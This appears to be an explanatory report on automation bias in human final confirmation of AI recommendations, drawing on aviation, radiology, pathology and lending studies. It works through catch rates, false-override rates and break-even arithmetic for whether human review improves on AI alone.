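# Automation bias and human final confirmation of AI recommendations in medicine and finance

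## What final confirmation is and how it can fail

Final confirmation is a step at which a person must approve, change or reject an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers and banks use it in much of their work, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the law requires human oversight. The person is meant to correct the system's mistakes and leave its correct recommendations unchanged, and can fail at either task.

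A radiologist who reads screening mammograms gives final confirmation many times in a morning. Software has already processed the images of a woman with no symptoms and assigned a category, such as "no suspicious finding". The radiologist looks at the same images, agrees or disagrees, and signs. The signature settles whether the woman is called back for more tests. A loan officer does something similar when a credit model scores a car loan application and recommends refusal. The officer has the payslips and account history on another screen, and must either confirm the refusal or enter a different decision. In both jobs, the signature or click looks the same whether the reviewer studied the evidence or glanced at the recommendation.

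### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to do nothing because the system gave none, instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation psychology. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

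Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a loan officer refuses a loan because the model misread the applicant's income, although the payslips in the file show the true figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a small tumour that the software left unmarked. In final confirmation, the two can be hard to tell apart. If a system returns a verdict on every case, "no suspicious finding" both leaves the tumour unflagged and recommends sending the patient home.

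*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, describes complacency as insufficient monitoring of automated output. A loan officer who has stopped opening the payslips is complacent even in a month when the model makes no mistakes. Automation bias can also affect an attentive officer, who opens the payslips, sees that they contradict the model, and follows the model anyway.

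Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. Complacency can cause it, but so can a quota that leaves ninety seconds for each file or a manager who discourages refusals. No single approval can reveal rubber-stamping, because it does not show what the reviewer would have done in a different case. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI in safety-critical engineering, makes the related point that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

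Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person gives a system's recommendation less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a loan officer might overrule a good credit model on a hunch about the applicant. This error is easy to overlook because a reviewer who often overrides the system looks conscientious.

Some wrong approvals fall under none of these headings. If a tumour is so faint that the radiologist would have missed it without the software, missing it is ordinary error. Accepting a recommendation without checking it in full is not always a fault either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human-factors research in which reliance is considered appropriate when trust matches the actual reliability of the aid. Someone who reviews a system that errs once in ten thousand low-stakes cases is right to move quickly, and will still occasionally approve a mistake. To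 show automation bias, a researcher therefore needs to know how people perform on the same cases without the system, and to be sure that evidence against the system's advice was available to them.

### The early aviation research

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with both features. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and at six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

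Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so plain error cannot explain the gap. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Justified trust is a poor explanation, because the same screen showed accurate gauges. The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at around 82% when it was about 94%.

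The aid nevertheless helped students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because it improved responses to routine events more than it worsened responses to the others. An institution that looked only at average accuracy would have rightly considered the aid a success, but would not have learned how users behaved when it failed.

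In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Neither a second crew member, nor an instruction that students must verify every directive, nor the word "Verify" beside each message made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. The participants were students earning course credit in a simple simulator, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for professionals.

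Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report, according to Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this only in an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never been there when they explained their decisions. This is a problem for institutions that rely on their reviewers' own accounts, because a reviewer can sincerely report a check that did not take place.

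In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance) and its disuse (neglect). The later idea of algorithm aversion descends from disuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is. They added a fourth term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a function without regard for human performance and leave the operator whatever work remains. Some confirmation jobs fit that description closely, such as when a bank automates a judgement and leaves an officer only to press the button. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, that complacency and automation bias affect novices and experts alike, and that training alone does not prevent the errors.

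### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose every recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Each case then falls into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | A: right decision stands | B: right decision spoiled |
| **AI wrong** | C: error goes through | D: error corrected |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, or D / (C + D). The false-override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision, or B / (A + B). Automation bias and rubber-stamping increase the count in cell C, and algorithm aversion increases the count in cell B. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer may replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. That case belongs in C because the reviewer has not corrected the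 error.

Many institutions can easily calculate the agreement rate, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), but it mixes good approvals with bad ones. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI, of which 50 are wrong, and each reviewer rejects 50. One rejects exactly the 50 wrong ones, while the other picks 50 at random. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the random picks will include an average of 2.5 wrong recommendations and 47.5 right ones.

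| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 950 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 5% |
| False-override rate | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 95 |

Both reviewers agree with the AI 95% of the time. Without a reviewer, there would have been 50 wrong decisions. The careful reviewer prevents all of them, while the random reviewer lets 47.5 through on average and adds another 47.5 by rejecting correct recommendations. A third reviewer could reject 50 correct recommendations and no wrong ones, which would result in 100 wrong decisions with the same 95% agreement. If c is the catch rate for the 50 wrong recommendations and f is the false-override rate for the 950 correct ones, the number of rejections is 50c + 950f. Any pair of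 rates that adds up to 50 rejections gives 95% agreement.

So we cannot detect rubber-stamping from the agreement rate, and reviewers can meet a target for it ("reviewers should override at least 5%") by rejecting files at random. Random reviewing can be detected because it rejects wrong and right recommendations at the same rate. The two rates are also equal, at zero, for a reviewer who approves everything. Review improves on the AI alone only when it removes more errors than it adds, and checking this requires finding out which recommendations were wrong.

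An audit that checks only overrides misses the errors that were approved. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and overrides 20, correctly each time. Checking only those 20 files would give the officer a perfect score, even though 30 errors remain among the 980 approvals. The auditor also has to sample the approvals, or plant recommendations known to be wrong and check whether the officer overrides them.

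### Separating bias from plain error

Even a well-measured catch rate does not show why an error went through. To investigate this, Goddard's thesis pooled four healthcare studies, three on interpreting heart tracings and one on nurses checking drug-infusion orders. Each compared people who had erroneous computer output with people who did not. The first group went wrong in 231 of 427 cases (about 54%) and the comparison group in 172 of 407 (about 42%). Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%. She calls the analysis small and indicative, but it suggests that a low catch rate is not a reliable measure of automation bias, because most of these mistakes would probably have happened without the computer.

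A more direct measure compares the clinician's answer before seeing the advice with the final answer afterward. A switch from right to wrong is called a negative consultation, and a switch from wrong to right a positive one. In the four studies that Goddard found, negative consultations made up between 6% and 11% of cases, though the benefit of the advice was usually larger. In one of these studies, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used an information system, although they switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases.

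AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, an automation-bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so this rate does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors.

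Counting negative consultations requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the interventions that reduce over-reliance. A radiologist or loan officer who sees the recommendation first has not committed to an answer, so the counts may understate over-reliance in ordinary work.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a laboratory trial, the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong and can calculate both rates, but the conditions are artificial. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the "AI" was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. A field trial compares real work with and without the system, or with and without a safeguard, so it can show whether outcomes improved. It often can't show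 which individual recommendations were wrong; for example, nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Operating records cover thousands of decisions under real workloads, but unless someone has established the right answers, they show little beyond agreement rates and time spent per case. A case report can show in detail how an error got past a reviewer, but not how often that happens, because the errors reviewers catch are rarely written up.

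## How much a human check can add

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of its recommendations, and the person reviewing them has a catch rate c and a false-override rate w. Wrong final decisions then have two origins. Some are AI errors that the reviewer let through, which make up e(1 − c) of all cases. Others are correct recommendations that the reviewer spoiled, which make up (1 − e)w. Adding them gives the error rate after review:

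error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

In words, the reviewer must repair more cases than they damage.

If an AI errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations, the reviewer corrects 2.0% of all cases (5% × 40%) and introduces errors into 1.9% (95% × 2%). The error rate falls from 5% to 4.9%, which is one fewer wrong decision per 1,000 cases reviewed.

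Now suppose a better model errs in only 1% of cases, and the reviewer works as before. The reviewer corrects the AI's error in 0.4% of cases and introduces an error in 1.98%. The error rate after review is 2.58%, more than two and a half times the AI's own rate, because the reviewer now has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override wrongly. This reviewer has no net effect on the error rate when the AI's error rate is w / (c + w), or about 4.8%. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, even a reviewer who caught every error would raise the error rate if they wrongly overrode more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

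A catch rate of 40% is not unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### When one error costs more than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let K be the cost of an AI error that gets through and L the cost of a correct recommendation that the reviewer spoils. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, review is worthwhile if

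e × c × K > (1 − e) × w × L

With an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer above does more good than harm if K is at least about five times L (1.98 / 0.4). That could easily be true when a radiologist checks mammograms that the software has marked "no suspicious finding", because an error that gets through is a missed cancer, while a false override means more tests for a healthy woman.

With the 5% AI, the reviewer slightly reduced the number of errors. But if wrongly overriding a correct recommendation does twice as much harm as letting an error through, the reviewer does nearly twice as much harm as good (3.8 against 2.0). Something like this can happen with mammograms that the software has marked as suspicious, because wrongly overriding the software sends a woman with cancer home. Review by the same radiologist may therefore be worthwhile for one type of recommendation but not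 the other, and a hospital can't detect this difference if it pools the results for both types.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The catch rate probably falls as the AI improves and its errors become rarer, although we have held it fixed so far. People searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a finding psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

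Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary caseload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session, where cancer was common, found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the session, but this difference was not statistically significant.

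Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they believed the patients were real.

One cause seems to be that people stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes research in which observers inspected less of the image before answering "absent" when targets were rare. Lapses of attention add to the problem. In studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an infrequent event, people also miss more of what seldom appears. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those studies used signals that vanished after a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

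People do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. When the effect does occur, it is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly, and only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy used bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

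These experiments all concern targets such as tumours and weapons, so applying them to final confirmation is an inference. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and a wrong recommendation becomes more like a rare target. If the comparison holds, improving the AI weakens the case for human review both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer is less likely to catch each one.

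### Checking takes effort

Overriding a recommendation usually takes more work than approving it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each beside a figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had written them. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and a randomly chosen half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

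Participants who had to enter the right figure let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%), though there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, far more than in most deployed systems. The break-even condition suggests that when errors are rare, a small drop in the false-override rate can outweigh a large drop in the catch rate. Making overrides more work could then improve average accuracy while letting more errors through.

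The share of errors caught depended far more on the kind of error than on effort. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can thus reject correct figures as well as miss errors.

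Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start made a meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, so professionals may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work.

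### Discrimination and threshold

In Beck's experiment, as in the mammogram study, catches and false alarms tended to rise and fall together. Signal detection theory explains why. It assumes that a reviewer has some degree of doubt about each recommendation and overrides the AI when that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some errors look plausible and some correct recommendations look odd. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more errors but also overrides more correct recommendations. To catch more errors without that side effect, the reviewer has to get better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, an ability the theory calls discrimination or sensitivity.

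The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = Z(c) − Z(w)

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For our reviewer, with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2%, d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.80. If doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, we can keep d′ at 1.80 and work out which threshold would produce the fewest errors.

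| AI error rate | Reviewer's threshold | Catch rate | False-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | As before | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | Fewest errors | 23% | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| 1% | As before | 40% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 1% | Fewest errors | 5% | 0.03% | 0.98% |

When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, this reviewer does best by overriding almost nothing. They would approve 95% of the AI's errors and reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.98%. This is the right policy for someone with this level of skill if approving a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one are equally harmful, though it would look like rubber-stamping to an auditor. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about the prevalence effect, which they consider sensible in most of life but dangerous in cancer screening, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

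Telling reviewers to "override more often" only moves their threshold for overriding. To better distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones, they need something else, such as evidence that the AI did not have or more knowledge of the subject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people fail to notice a problem.

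A recommendation can move a person's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 online participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The threshold in this study was for saying that the theme was present, not for overriding the AI. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and two of these groups also had explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

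Accuracy and discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than the control group did. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations lower. The threshold of the group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group's. A lower threshold means fewer missed themes and more falsely identified ones. If the task were identifying suspects, Benk and Miller's example, the same accuracy could come with more false accusations.

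Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because their "experts" were members of the public who did well on a knowledge test, and a study of 290 people could have missed an effect.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

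Adding a second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 60% of the AI's errors, independently of each other, together they miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If the second copies the first, they still miss 60%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of r, together they miss m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 48%.

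Two reviewers' errors can be correlated even if neither copies the other, because they may have the same training or the same incomplete file. In 2020, for example, three people at Citibank approved a mistaken payment after misunderstanding the same software. Making each reviewer decide before seeing the other's answer prevents copying but can't remove a shared misunderstanding.

Cases that an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It examined how a second person, working without AI advice, answered when the first person and the AI had disagreed. When the first person was right and the AI wrong, the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. When the AI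 was right and the first person wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

A group whose members share a bias can do worse than one person. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting amplifies the typical member's tendency, so it helps only if that member is right more than half the time.

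Adding a second reviewer can raise the error rate even when the two work fully independently, because each wrongly overrides some correct recommendations that the other would have left alone. Suppose two copies of our reviewer check the AI with the 5% error rate, and either can override it. Together they catch 64% of its errors but wrongly override almost 4% of its correct recommendations. The error rate after review is 5.6%, which is worse than with one reviewer (4.9%) or with the AI alone. If both must agree before overriding, they catch only 16% of the errors but override almost no correct recommendations, and the error rate is 4.2%. Letting either reviewer block a recommendation makes sense mainly when a missed error is much more harmful than a needless override.

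The second reviewer could also be a different AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The systems evidently missed partly different errors, which is encouraging, but the seven that none of them found were all deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we can't tell whether a panel of AIs would pass the break-even test.

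### What pooled experiments show

The break-even condition follows from arithmetic, but how often reviewers meet it has to be measured. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in final confirmation.

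The human-AI combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was 73% accurate in two tasks that used the same interface and the same pool of participants. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so having a person decide reduced the error rate from the AI's 27% to 10%. People identifying fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so having a person decide raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better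 at judging when to trust the AI, though their analysis doesn't test this directly.

The datasets that Berger and colleagues assembled allow a rough estimate of the catch rate and the false-override rate. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right. People kept their answer in 80% of these, correcting the AI's error in about 10% of all cases. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of these, rejecting a correct recommendation in about 14% of all cases. People therefore caught around 45% of the AI's errors and overrode around 18% of its correct recommendations. On average, they would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation, though results differed greatly between tasks. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people relying on the AI too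 little overall and not distinguishing correct from incorrect advice well enough.

Newer AI has not obviously changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found 420 eligible papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are less reliable than those of the earlier review.

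Many medical studies measure how much AI helps clinicians, but not how much clinicians improve on the AI, because they don't test the AI alone. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases with AI and 82% without it. The paper describes the overall improvement as slight and not statistically significant.

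The experiments may also underestimate what experienced reviewers can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten gave participants feedback on whether their answers were correct. The typical participant had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Compared with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, the combination scored 0.12 standard deviations higher when participants received feedback and 0.17 lower when they did not, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

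## Experiments with clinicians who were shown wrong AI advice

Researchers often study how clinicians respond to AI errors by deliberately giving them incorrect advice. Several groups have done this with dermatologists, radiologists and general physicians.

Estimates of the harm done by wrong AI advice depend on whether it is compared with correct advice or with no advice. Suppose clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with correct AI advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 20 points, but only 10 of those are harm from the wrong advice, and the other 10 are the benefit of the correct advice. An experiment can't separate the two unless it also tests clinicians without advice, and some of the best-known experiments did not.

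### Skin lesions, mammograms and chest X-rays

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven possible diagnoses. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Each person gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's output, and could then change their answer. When the AI displayed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

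The researchers then made the AI faulty by swapping its probabilities whenever it ranked the correct diagnosis first, so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first instead. The 155 people in this comparison had a median gain in accuracy of 9.5 percentage points with the working AI and a median loss of 6.3 points with the faulty one. People at every level of experience were susceptible. Everyone had answered before seeing the AI's output, so the loss came from people abandoning correct diagnoses. But if these 155 people started near the overall average accuracy of about 64%, they must have kept most of their correct diagnoses.

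Experts who disagreed with the working AI's top choice changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they had been confident in it and 54% of the time if they had not. Keeping a diagnosis they were confident in served them well, because confident experts were usually right. The least experienced people tended to accept contrary advice even when they were confident.

The AI in that experiment is now old, but a stronger one produced a similar benefit. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% accuracy with a model called PanDerm. The model scored 81% by itself, so the clinicians' judgement added no measurable accuracy.

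Radiologists did far worse when the advice was wrong in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the software seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

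| Readers | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column is calculated with the break-even formula, w / (c + w), where c is the third column and w is 100% minus the second. Even the very experienced readers would reduce the number of wrong ratings only if the software erred in more than 28% of cases. This threshold is high partly because they replaced about 18% of the software's correct suggestions with a wrong category. The calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad, although a difference between neighbouring categories may not change what happens to the patient.

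Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, without an unaided comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers came from being misled by wrong suggestions and how much from losing the help of correct ones. Either way, their ratings followed the software closely.

Another 2023 experiment, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients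 without AI and six more with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one.

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with the standard model and 61.7% with the biased one. Compared with no AI, the biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 points and the standard model raised it by about 3, which together make up the 14-point gap between the models. In this experiment, at least, comparing wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice overstates the harm only slightly.

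### Whether explanations help reviewers notice errors

Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations, a popular remedy, would help clinicians discount predictions from a model that relied on something irrelevant. Some clinicians, chosen at random, saw information with each prediction about how the model had used the X-ray. With these explanations, accuracy was 77.4% with the standard model and 63.9% with the biased one. The 2-point improvement with the biased model was not statistically significant, and clinicians were still about nine points less accurate than with no AI. Two-thirds of them had not known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

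Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and earned money for accuracy. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The students relied more on advice that came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct.

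If these two effects stayed the same at every error rate, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 52% of the time (4.6 / 8.9). Almost every system in use would exceed that threshold, so a hospital that judged explanations by average accuracy would adopt them, even though its reviewers would then catch fewer of the AI's errors.

### Correct judgements that the AI reversed

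Researchers can also separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this with 28 experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The wrong advice came from the real mistakes of a working AI, which detected cells accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

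The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. The threshold matters because one kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably. If an expert wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation.

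This rule excludes errors that the expert had already made without the AI. The AI may still not have caused some of the 38 remaining reversals (about 7% of assessments). Pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a great deal when made by eye, and an expert who said 24% the first time might say 27% two weeks later without AI. None of the experts repeated the task without AI, so there is no way to know how often this happened.

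For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit, and in the same number without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

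The evidence for greater severity is weak. With 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when rushed is stronger. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's figure and 1 means adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The researchers caution that time pressure in a hospital comes from having many cases to get through, so a countdown on each image may not reproduce it.

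The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and access to the AI raised average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A laboratory should therefore not assume that a pathologist who signs off confidently has checked the case independently.

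### When radiologists give the AI too little weight

The pathologists' final estimates were close to a simple average of their first estimates and the AI's. Each extra point in a pathologist's first estimate raised the final estimate by about 0.55 points, and each extra point in the AI's estimate raised it by about 0.44.

If the expert is right and the AI's estimate is 40 points too high, the final estimate with these weights will be about 18 points too high, which looks like over-reliance. If the AI is right and the expert's estimate is 40 points too high, the final estimate will be about 22 points too high, which looks like under-reliance. Averaging the two estimates in this way produces both patterns, so a study that examines only the AI's errors will find only over-reliance. The experts gave bad advice less weight than good advice, but they couldn't ignore it altogether.

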